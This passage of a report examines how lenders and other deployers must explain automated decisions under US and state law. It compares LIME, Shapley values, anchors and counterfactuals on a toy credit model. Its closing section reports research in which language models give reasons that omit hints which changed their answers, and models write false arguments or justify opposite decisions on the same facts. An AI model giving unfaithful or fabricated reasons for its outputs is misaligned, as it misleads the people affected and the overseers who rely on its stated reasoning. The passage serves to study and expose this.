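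- If it assigns all 30 points to area, area comes first and the default second.
- If it assigns all 30 to income, income comes first and the postcode disappears from the letter.
- If it assigns 15 to each, the default comes first with 20.

Shapley values, a formula for sharing out joint effects, would give the equal split if the lender compared her with someone who has a regular income, no default and an address outside area Z. This division is consistent, but nothing in Regulation B makes it the correct one. A lender that wanted to hide its use of postcodes could choose the division that suits it and still cite a recognised method.

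A better solution is to treat "lives in area Z without a regular income" as a single factor, since this is what the formula scores. Its shortfall is then 30, compared with 20 for the default. With all applicants as the baseline, the default could rank first only if more than a third of applicants lived in area Z without a regular income. To describe the factor accurately, the lender would have to name both parts, because naming only "income" would hide the postcode.

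This solution works only if someone can find the combination. In a formula with three features, it is easy to see. A model built from several hundred decision trees may contain thousands. The lender would need a separate procedure to find out which of them mattered for a particular applicant, and the commentary does not describe one.

### Complex models after the CFPB withdrew its guidance

The bureau had tried to fill this gap. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not use its model's opacity as an excuse. In a footnote, the bureau said that lenders relying on post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

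Circular 2023-03 followed in September 2023 and dealt with the checklist of reasons on Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders had begun to use data that nobody had in mind when the forms were written, such as where customers shop. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of her spending, the bureau thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as a reason. The lender might have to name the type of business or the goods she had bought.

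On 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Lenders lost the clearest official account of how an old rule applies to new models, but the circulars had only interpreted the duty. The statute and Regulation B still impose it, and neither contains an exception for complex models. The point about checklists also remains in the instructions to the sample forms. According to CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, ticking the closest reason on the form is not enough if the lender used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

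The explicit demand that lenders validate their approximations is gone, but a lender that uses one should still validate it. Reasons have to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and a lender that has never compared its explanations with its model has no evidence that its reasons do this. Applicants can sue lenders for breaches of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a court could examine whether a lender's reasons are accurate even if the bureau does not.

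### Colorado's reasons for decisions beyond credit

Colorado has extended the duty to explain beyond lending. The Colorado General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (SB 26-189, 2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect.

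Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer (the organisation that uses the technology) must describe the decision and the technology's role in it in plain language. It must also tell the person how to find out the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. The act does not expressly require reasons for the outcome, and it leaves the details of these notices to the attorney general.

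The attorney general's draft rules of August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would add a requirement that deployers state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a reason rests on an inference, the deployer would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an employer rejects someone because of her socioeconomic status, which its system has inferred from her job history and where she lives. The employer would have to tell her all of this. If a reason rests on a score, the deployer would have to disclose the score and the personal data used to produce it.

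Federal credit law requires less. If a Colorado landlord used the small credit model's formula to choose tenants and did not have to send a federal notice, the August draft would require the landlord to tell the refused applicant that she had scored 10 and that the score was based on her default, her income and her address. She would still not learn how income and address interact, because the draft accepts short reasons such as "credit score and length of employment".

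The draft also contains a rule, much like the one in the withdrawn 2022 circular, that a deployer does not comply if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. A law-firm article on Mondaq gives more relaxed advice about the new state laws in general. It says that a business that cannot explain a particular result can still describe the data, the policies and the model version, and should explain what it can. Under the August draft, that description would not be enough without the principal reasons.

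A revised draft of 6 October kept the requirements on principal reasons, scores and inferences, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). The department adopted its rules on 19 November. The adopted text is the one to use when writing a notice, since the drafts show only how the department's thinking developed.

The change is smaller for lenders. The act accepts a federal credit notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The August draft said explicitly that the federal reasons were enough if the lender added the information about data, corrections and human review. The refused applicant could then ask what types of data were used, and the answer should include her address even if the lender's reasons had not mentioned it.

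Deployers do not have to disclose trade secrets, but they must tell the person that they are withholding something. Under the August draft, a developer that keeps a trade secret from a deployer would have to cite its legal authority for doing so and find another way to supply the information the act requires. This matters when a bank or employer has bought a system it does not understand. The person affected has no comparable way to test a claim of secrecy, and she cannot sue under the act because only the attorney general can enforce it.

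The act also excludes fraud prevention, so it would not cover a tool like the British one that flags suspect benefit claims. It lists public benefits as a covered subject, but the department interprets it as not applying to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

Enforcement may start late because xAI is challenging the act in federal court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask the court to block the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

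### California and Connecticut

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also start to apply on 1 January 2027. A business must notify people before it uses the technology to make a significant decision about them, such as one on a loan, a home or a job. Afterwards they can ask how it worked in their case. Section 7222 of the regulations requires the business to explain the logic so that they can understand how the technology processed their data to produce an output about them, and how the business used that output. Of the three states' rules, this comes closest to the European duty. An adequate answer to the refused applicant would have to mention the postcode and probably its link with income.

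However, the rules exempt trade secrets and do not set up a procedure like the European one for weighing claims of secrecy. They also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Mondaq notes that the rules still cover a system if a reviewer merely approves its output. For a system to fall outside the rules, the reviewer must know how to use the output and have the authority to change the decision.

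Many lenders will escape the rules for a different reason. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that the scope of the underlying privacy law excludes many automated systems. That law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act on financial privacy, which includes much of what a bank collects from loan applicants. A person refused a loan in California may therefore have to rely on the federal credit rule, while someone refused a job can use the new California rules.

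Connecticut's law covers only employment. *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026, Public Act 26-15) requires an employer that deploys an automated decision tool on or after 1 October 2027 to notify the applicant or employee before making the decision. The notice must describe the tool's purpose, the categories and sources of personal data, and how the tool will assess the data. These provisions do not require the employer to give reasons afterwards, so a rejected applicant may know that the tool used her address but not whether the address affected the decision.

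Connecticut also exempts trade secrets, but anyone who withholds information must say so and give the basis for withholding it. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these provisions, can then check that basis.

### Secret scores and due process

The due process clauses of the Constitution require fair procedures when the government takes away a person's life, liberty or property. They do not bind private lenders, but they can help people whom a public body imprisons or dismisses because of a score. Two cases show that this protection depends heavily on what the person can check.

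Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company that made COMPAS kept its weighting of the factors secret.

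In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the score, which came from his own answers and public records. The trial judge had also given other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. For future cases, the court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing a score to carry warnings, among them that the method is secret and that some studies suggest the tool may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

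Checking the inputs is a weak safeguard. The refused loan applicant could confirm that the lender had recorded her income, default and postcode correctly and still not know how it had combined them. The warnings advise caution but give a judge no way to find out whether a particular score is wrong.

In the Houston case, the school district rated teachers partly with scores that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results, and it used low scores as grounds for dismissal. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and the district did not check its results. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. Each score also depended on other teachers' results, so correcting one mistake could change the other scores.

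In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal court in Texas rejected several of the union's claims but let its claim about fair procedure go to trial. The parties settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

The two courts decided different questions. The Wisconsin court considered whether a sentence could stand when the judge had independent reasons for it. The Texas court considered only whether a jury could find the procedure unfair, and it had evidence that teachers might lose their jobs because of the score itself. Loomis could at least check his own data, whereas a teacher could not recalculate a score that depended on thousands of other people's results. Neither ruling binds courts nationwide, and the Texas decision carries less weight as a precedent because it came from a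 trial court.

The Texas court also accepted that SAS might be entitled to keep its method secret. If that left teachers unable to check their scores, the court said, the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secret intact. A public body that buys a secret model may therefore be allowed to keep the formula hidden but not to dismiss anyone based on its results.

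## Computing reasons from a model's inputs and outputs

European and United States law can both oblige a lender to give reasons for a refusal, but neither specifies how to find those reasons in a model with hundreds of interacting features. Four general methods for finding them are LIME, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactual explanations. In each, the lender changes details in an applicant's record, runs the model again and sees how the output responds, without needing to look inside the model. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, describes LIME and Shapley values as ways of analysing the relationship between inputs and outputs.

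For the applicant with no regular income, a recorded default and an address in area Z, the postcode can account for 30, 15 or none of the points she lost, depending on which definition the lender chooses for the calculation. Each figure is correct under its own definition.

### LIME fits a simple model around the applicant

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single case. Their method, LIME, has four steps:

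1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's record by changing some of her features at random.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles her.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results and report its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model to explain, and z is an altered copy with weight π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the applicant. The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations, usually by capping the number of features g may use.

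The small credit model allows only eight kinds of applicant, so the lender can use all of them and skip the random sampling. If it gives all eight the same weight, the best linear fit is

Score ≈ 67.5 − 20·D − 15·(1 − I) − 15·Z

The linear model counts the default as 20 points. It cannot express a deduction that applies only to the combination of income and area, so it splits those 30 points into 15 for each. The fit matches all eight decisions, but each score is off by 7.5 points. The refused applicant, for example, gets 17.5 instead of 10.

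The lender could instead put weight only on the applicant and on the three people who differ from her in one feature. Without the default she would score 30, and with a regular income or a different address she would score 40. A linear model can match these four scores exactly:

Score ≈ 90 − 20·D − 30·(1 − I) − 30·Z

Income and area now count 30 each, and the default comes last. But this fit describes people further away less accurately. Someone with a regular income, a default and an address outside area Z would get 70 from this fit and be approved, whereas the real model gives 40 and the lender refuses.

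The kernel width σ determines where the result falls between these two extremes. If d² is the number of features changed, the coefficients for area and income are both 30/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). At a width of about 1.2, all three features have a coefficient of 20. A slightly wider kernel ranks the default first, and a slightly narrower one ranks income and area first, but nothing about the applicant or the loan determines which width is right.

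Wachter and colleagues raise this objection to LIME in an appendix, using the analogy of a driver who asks which way is north. Pointing is a good answer for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In their single-input example, lines fitted over different ranges slope in opposite directions, and one line predicts a score of −10 where the true score is 91.5.

The cap on the number of features also affects the explanation. With equal weights and room for one feature, LIME would report only the default, which is what the lender wrote in its letter. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a short linear explanation may not be faithful if the model is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggest estimating the error on the altered copies and showing it to the user. For the equal-weight fit, the lender would then have to tell her that the explanation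 misses her score by 7.5 points, so she would at least know that something is missing.

### Shapley values share out the gap from a baseline

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated features as the players and called the resulting attributions SHAP values. The calculation starts from the feature values of a reference person or group, called the baseline, and switches them one at a time to the applicant's values. The effect of switching a feature can depend on which features were switched before it, so the method averages that effect over every possible order.

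The baseline is a person with a regular income, no default and an address outside area Z. That person scores 60 and the applicant scores 10, which leaves 50 points to share out.

| Order of switching | Default | Income | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, income, area | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| Default, area, income | −20 | −30 | 0 |
| Income, default, area | −20 | 0 | −30 |
| Income, area, default | −20 | 0 | −30 |
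| Area, default, income | −20 | −30 | 0 |
| Area, income, default | −20 | −30 | 0 |
| Average | −20 | −15 | −15 |

Whichever of income and area comes second triggers the whole 30-point deduction. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 15. The general formula for feature i gives the same averages without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

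M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline. A feature missing from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values under one particular set of weights. These weights force the fit to be exact for both the applicant and the baseline. In the example, that fit is 60 − 20·D − 15·(1 − I) − 15·Z. It has the same coefficients as LIME with equal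 weights, but it gets the applicant's score right.

This uniqueness result, often cited in favour of SHAP, applies only once the provider has picked a baseline. Suppose the lender compares her with a successful applicant from her own area who has a regular income and no default. The default still gets −20, income gets −30, and area gets 0 because both applicants live in the same area. If the lender instead compares her with someone outside area Z who also has no regular income, area gets the full −30 and income gets 0.

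*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that data of this kind rarely contains a neutral reference point, and that using zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the attributions. According to *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), Google's guidance recommends a single baseline only when an informative reference value exists.

Lenders more often compare an applicant with a whole group. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the values for a group are the average of the values obtained by using each member as the baseline, so the make-up of the group matters in the same way. With the same shares of applicants as in the points-table example (10% with a default, 20% without a regular income and 25% in area Z), and assuming these facts are independent, the default gets −18, income −15 and area −13.5. If the share in area Z is 90% rather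 than 25%, income gets −22.8 and area only −1.8. As with the comparison methods in United States credit law, the postcode drops down the list when most applicants share it.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) argues that the background group should depend on the question someone wants to answer. This is sensible, and it shows why the same-area baseline is wrong here. That baseline shows how she differs from neighbours who got a loan. Someone who suspects redlining wants to know why people elsewhere with the same finances got one, which only a baseline from outside the area can show.

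The provider also has to decide how to fill in the features that are not in S. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which account for how features vary together in the data, and then assumed independence to make the calculation practical. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls the two versions observational and interventional, respectively, and reports that people mainly use the interventional one.

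The interventional and observational versions can give very different results. Suppose the lender's records also list each applicant's nearest branch, which matches area Z perfectly, and the formula ignores it. With the original shares of applicants, the interventional version gives the branch 0 and area −13.5. The observational version treats the two as interchangeable and gives each −5.25, while income's attribution grows to −18. Area looks minor partly because its attribution is split equally with a column the model never uses. Anyone judging a SHAP explanation should ask which version produced it. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) also finds that the choice of feature distribution changes attributions in kind as well as in size.

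### Anchors look for a sufficient rule

In *Anchors*, published two years after LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) criticised linear explanations, including their own, for leaving people unsure which other cases the explanations apply to. An anchor is an if-then rule that holds for the applicant and almost guarantees the model's output, whatever her other features are.

A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same output as the case being explained, and the researchers required at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. When several rules are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the largest coverage. A basic search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, testing each candidate on sampled cases, until the rule is precise enough.

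The applicant satisfies two different rules that are exact and contain nothing superfluous:

- If the applicant has a recorded default, refuse.
- If the applicant has no regular income and lives in area Z, refuse.

The basic search finds the default after one step and stops. That rule also has higher coverage, since under the original shares 10% of applicants have a default and only 5% live in area Z without a regular income. The lender could therefore follow a published method exactly and get the sentence in its letter.

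The 95% threshold can also allow an anchor to leave out the postcode. Suppose 95% of the lender's applicants live in area Z. The rule "no regular income" then has a precision of 95.5% and covers twice as many people as the rule about defaults. It qualifies as an anchor, although an applicant with no regular income and no default who lives outside area Z would get the loan.

Anchors can also reveal that a model relies on a sensitive feature. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained a model trained on records of released prisoners, one rule for predicting rearrest included being male and black. They concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. In their user study, people who saw anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately, and with less effort, than people who saw linear explanations. An exact anchor gives an applicant a reliable statement about everyone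 who fits the rule, but it doesn't show whether another rule would have led to the same refusal.

### Counterfactuals look for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues search for a record x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's record x and gets a chosen output y′. Their objective is

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises records whose output differs from the chosen output, and the second penalises distance from the real record. The computer repeatedly solves for x′ and increases λ until the output is close enough to the chosen output.

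The explanation then depends on how the provider measures distance. Barocas and colleagues point out that features are measured on different scales, with no natural way to convert a pound of income into a year at the same address. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies, measured by its median absolute deviation, and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that involve changing only a few features.

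They show how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. They looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. With a plain squared distance, and race restricted to its two real values, the method changed one student's earlier grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. With their recommended distance, it kept earlier grades the same and changed the test score.

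For the refused applicant, no single change is enough. Two pairs of changes work, and each would give her 60 points:

- clear the default and gain a regular income
- clear the default and move out of area Z

If she gained an income and moved but still had the default, she would score 40. Both explanations therefore include the default, but only the second shows that the lender considers where she lives.

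The recommended distance can't be used to choose between the two explanations, because it divides by each feature's median absolute deviation, which is zero when most people share the same value of a yes/no feature. If the lender counts changes instead, the two explanations tie. If it divides by the standard deviation, moving is very slightly closer under the original shares of applicants, because living in area Z is a little more common than having no regular income. None of these measures reflects how hard it is to move house or find a steady job.

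A counterfactual may also not be the closest one. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual strong if no nearer record gets a different decision, and weak if it only has to get a different decision itself. Practical software usually searches locally and returns weak counterfactuals. A lender can check every possible record if there are only eight, but normally cannot if each record has hundreds of features.

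An explanation can be odd and still be correct. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), researchers searched for the smallest single change that would get a rejected applicant accepted, using German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan records often used for testing. In the closest case, the model would have accepted the applicant if they had requested 38 more in credit. LIME also gave the amount requested a positive weight for this person. The explanation is faithful to the model and exposes a fault that a more sensible-sounding reason would hide, though a lender might be tempted to suppress it as implausible.

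### One applicant and nine correct answers

The table collects the results for the refused applicant. For LIME and Shapley values it gives the points lost to each feature.

| Method and choice | Default | No regular income | Area Z | Does the postcode appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weight on all eight records | 20 | 15 | 15 | Yes, unless the lender reports only the top feature |
| LIME, records at most one change away | 20 | 30 | 30 | Yes, in joint first place |
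| Shapley, baseline with income, no default, outside Z | 20 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| Shapley, baseline with income, no default, inside Z | 20 | 30 | 0 | No |
| Shapley, baseline without income or default, outside Z | 20 | 0 | 30 | Yes, in first place |
| Anchor, shortest rule | Whole rule | – | – | No |
| Anchor, other exact rule | – | Part of rule | Part of rule | Yes |
| Counterfactual, first pair | Clear it | Gain an income | – | No |
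| Counterfactual, second pair | Clear it | – | Move away | Yes |

A lender can hide its use of postcodes without making a false statement by choosing a "No" row. It can also end up with one unintentionally by accepting its software's default settings.

The attributions in the table all explain the score, but the lender could explain the decision instead, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. With the first Shapley baseline, the default then gets two-thirds of the responsibility, and income and postcode get one-sixth each. The default's share is four times the postcode's, even though the postcode was part of the larger deduction. LIME with records at most one change away gives every feature zero, because the lender would refuse all four of those applicants.

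The clearest explanation is still a single deduction of 30 points for living in area Z without a regular income, but none of the four methods by itself reports it that way. In a larger model, a lender can look for such combinations by repeating the Shapley calculation with different baselines. If the share for area changes from 0 to 15 to 30 depending on the income and address of the person used as the baseline, area is interacting with another feature, and a single number for it will mislead. Whoever judges the explanation should ask for the method, the output it explains, the baseline or weights, and the number of features the lender left out, because a figure such as "area: 15 points" has no definite meaning without them.

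### The case for leaving the model closed

Wachter and colleagues regard it as a strength that their method reveals only part of a model. They doubt that describing the internal logic would help the people affected much, because a modern network can have more than ten million parameters and people can hold only about seven items in working memory. They warn that a law requiring lenders to make the internal logic intelligible to everyone could rule out many standard methods.

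A counterfactual avoids the problem because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the applicant, such as her income. The idea draws on a philosophical account of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it had been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this to decisions, so that a fact explains a refusal if the lender would not have refused without it.

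They also ask for much more than the law required when they wrote. They want organisations to give counterfactuals for approvals as well as refusals, including when a human took part in the decision. They want each person to receive several different counterfactuals, and they suggest an online service through which people or auditors could request more. The organisation would have to calculate the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model it used.

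The proposal works for the refused applicant because it asks for several counterfactuals. If she receives both pairs, she can see that moving house would help her as much as a regular income, which is strong evidence that her postcode counted. She would learn nothing about the postcode from the first pair alone. But Wachter and colleagues assume reasonable limits on how many counterfactuals an organisation must provide when they argue that these are unlikely to expose trade secrets. A limit of one would hide the lender's postcode rule as well as it would protect the formula.

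They acknowledge that counterfactuals provide no statistical evidence about bias and may not be enough for someone who needs to understand how a system works or why it reached its decision. A feature that stays the same in a counterfactual may still have affected the decision. In the law school example, the method changed the race of the black students but not of the white ones, although the same network had scored them all. Their case for counterfactuals is therefore convincing for an applicant who wants to correct an error in her file or improve her chances next time, but much weaker for one who suspects that the rule itself is unfair.

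### How often the methods disagree

Researchers have measured how often this happens with realistic models. In an early study, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Almost all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person.

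Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the refused applicant's LIME fit with equal weights, the default ranks first, and income and area tie for second. In the fit with nearby records only, the top two features are income and area. However the tie is broken, the two lists share one feature out of two, so the agreement is 0.5.

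The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records from the reoffending tool COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on German Credit, which has more features, and tended to disagree more when the model was more complex. However, LIME and one version of SHAP agreed closely on images. Random noise explains little of the disagreement, because the researchers used very large samples or kept sampling until the results settled.

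They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. A lender's staff would probably do no better unless the lender had chosen the method in advance.

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) later reported similar results on German Credit. Several versions of SHAP agreed on the ten most important features, but LIME shared only six of them. Agreement among the SHAP versions is weak evidence that they are right, since they all use the same formula.

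SHAP can even give different reasons for the same prediction when it is run again. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explained the same predictions of the same models several times. In one example, a model classed a loan applicant as a bad risk with high confidence. The three main reasons in the first run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In the second run, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

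The cause is sampling. For each feature, an exact calculation goes through 2^(M−1) sets of features, where M is the total number of features. That means four sets in the small credit model but 32,768 in the 16-feature version of German Credit that Hwang and colleagues used. Software therefore samples the sets, and it also replaces the full background data with a small random selection. The researchers used 100 background records, as is common in SHAP's official tutorials. They could not fully separate the two sources of randomness, but a rejected applicant would have the same problem whichever one caused it.

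Some remedies only hide the variation. Summarising the background data into clusters made repeated runs more alike, but the results could then differ sharply from those for the full data. A lender that fixed the random seed would get the same explanation every time, without knowing whether another seed would have changed it. Hwang and colleagues advise treating a single run as one draw from a range of possible explanations. A lender following this advice would run the calculation several times before sending a letter, and would not present a feature as the main reason if it ranked first in only some of the runs.

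Agreement between methods or runs would still not prove that an explanation is faithful, which needs tests of its own.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) tried to rank the methods by how well they could support the duties in the EU's AI Act. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and brevity. For each article of the Act, they then decided which properties it requires and averaged the ratings within three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. A method's final score for an article is the plain average of the groups that the article requires.

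For Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP scored highest, at 0.80 out of 1, ahead of anchors at 0.68. The published ratings and formula also give 0.67 for DiCE, a tool that generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME.

Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates of the ratings behind these scores, then revised every one after reviewing the literature. The ratings are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the study. The researchers chose to weight the three groups equally, and no court has confirmed their reading of what Article 86 requires. They state that a high score does not prove compliance.

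They changed the weight of each legal requirement by up to 0.2, and the ranking held. But they did not vary the ratings in the same way, and these look less secure. They gave SHAP 4 for stability, reasoning that its results are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but Hwang and colleagues found that this is not true of the sampled versions. They gave LIME 1, although *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* found it the most stable method on German Credit by that paper's measure. If SHAP's stability rating fell to 1, its score for Article 86 would drop from 0.80 to 0.67, just behind anchors.

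The scoring also gives each method a single rating, regardless of the provider's settings. SHAP received full marks for including every feature that influenced the output. For the refused applicant, it does so if the baseline is someone with a regular income, no default and an address outside area Z, but it omits her postcode if the baseline is anyone who lives inside area Z. A lender that chose SHAP because of this ranking would still have to choose the baseline, and that choice would determine whether she learns that her postcode affected the decision.

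## Reasons written by language models

An attribution is a list of numbers that someone still has to turn into a letter. Arunkumar (2026) notes in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* that language models increasingly write the explanations people receive when a rule system refuses their request. A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. Language models can also make the decision itself.

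By default, nothing ensures that the wording of such a letter matches the credit model's output. The lender has to ensure this by giving the language model a record of the deductions and checking the finished letter against it. If the language model made the decision, no such record exists, and the lender has to test the stated reasons by changing the application and seeing whether the decision changes.

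### Who decides, and when the reasons appear

A language model can come to write a reason in three ways. Call the application x, the decision y and the explanation e.

- **It decides, then explains.** The language model produces y from x, and afterwards produces e from x and y.
- **It reasons in writing, then decides.** The language model produces a reasoning text c from x, then produces y from x and c together. The provider shows c to the applicant.
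- **It words another system's decision.** The credit model f computes y = f(x), and the language model produces e from x and y.

When the language model only words the explanation, f is not among its inputs. Suppose the lender gives it the refused applicant's file and the word "refused". Those inputs don't show that area Z lowered her score by 30 points, and a recorded default is the obvious reason to give. The lender could end up with its misleading letter even though nobody meant to hide the postcode.

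Reasoning written before the decision can affect it, because the reasoning c is an input to the decision y. But the application x is also an input, so the postcode can affect the decision directly, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

### Why a fluent reason need not be the cause

After a language model learns to predict text, its developers usually train it further by rewarding answers that graders prefer. The graders see only the text, not the computation behind it, so a convincing false reason can earn the same reward as a true one. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about programs that learn to explain from human explanations applies here on a much larger scale.

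In a study of bias, *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) told five language models about a person and a decision, such as a refused loan, and asked them to justify it. Veldanda then asked the same models to justify the opposite decision on the same facts. They did so in 396 of 400 cases, and the other four failed because of technical errors. If a model can justify either outcome from the same file, readers can learn very little from a sensible justification about why the decision was made.

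### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasons

The standard test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with one addition that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to B.
4. Check whether the reasons mention the remark.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and similar cues changed language models' answers without appearing in the models' written reasoning. Some of the questions were about people, and according to Veldanda, the models often gave stereotyped answers and justified them on other grounds.

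In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that these models often produced false arguments for those answers. According to Young, they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

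Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Written hints changed 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models between 39.7% and 89.9%. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

| Hint | Share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% |
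| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The improvement since 2025 is smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, but Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed. A second way of classifying the same cases raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the figure for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Anyone who quotes a rate from such a test should therefore state which hint was used and how the cases were counted.

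Young's most useful result for explanations is that the models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but it might also arise because final answers are short and the models were asked only to choose an option. Either way, an applicant who receives only the final answer would usually not learn what influenced it, even when the provider could find this in the reasoning text.

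These tests use artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looks for the same fault without hints, by asking logically equivalent questions and checking whether the model switches its argument to suit the answer. It found lower rates, at 13% for the small model GPT-4o-mini and, among the more advanced models, between 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and 2.17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates are not comparable with those from hint tests, which count only answers that the hint changed and so do not show how often a model's ordinary reasoning is wrong.

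### The same test on a loan application

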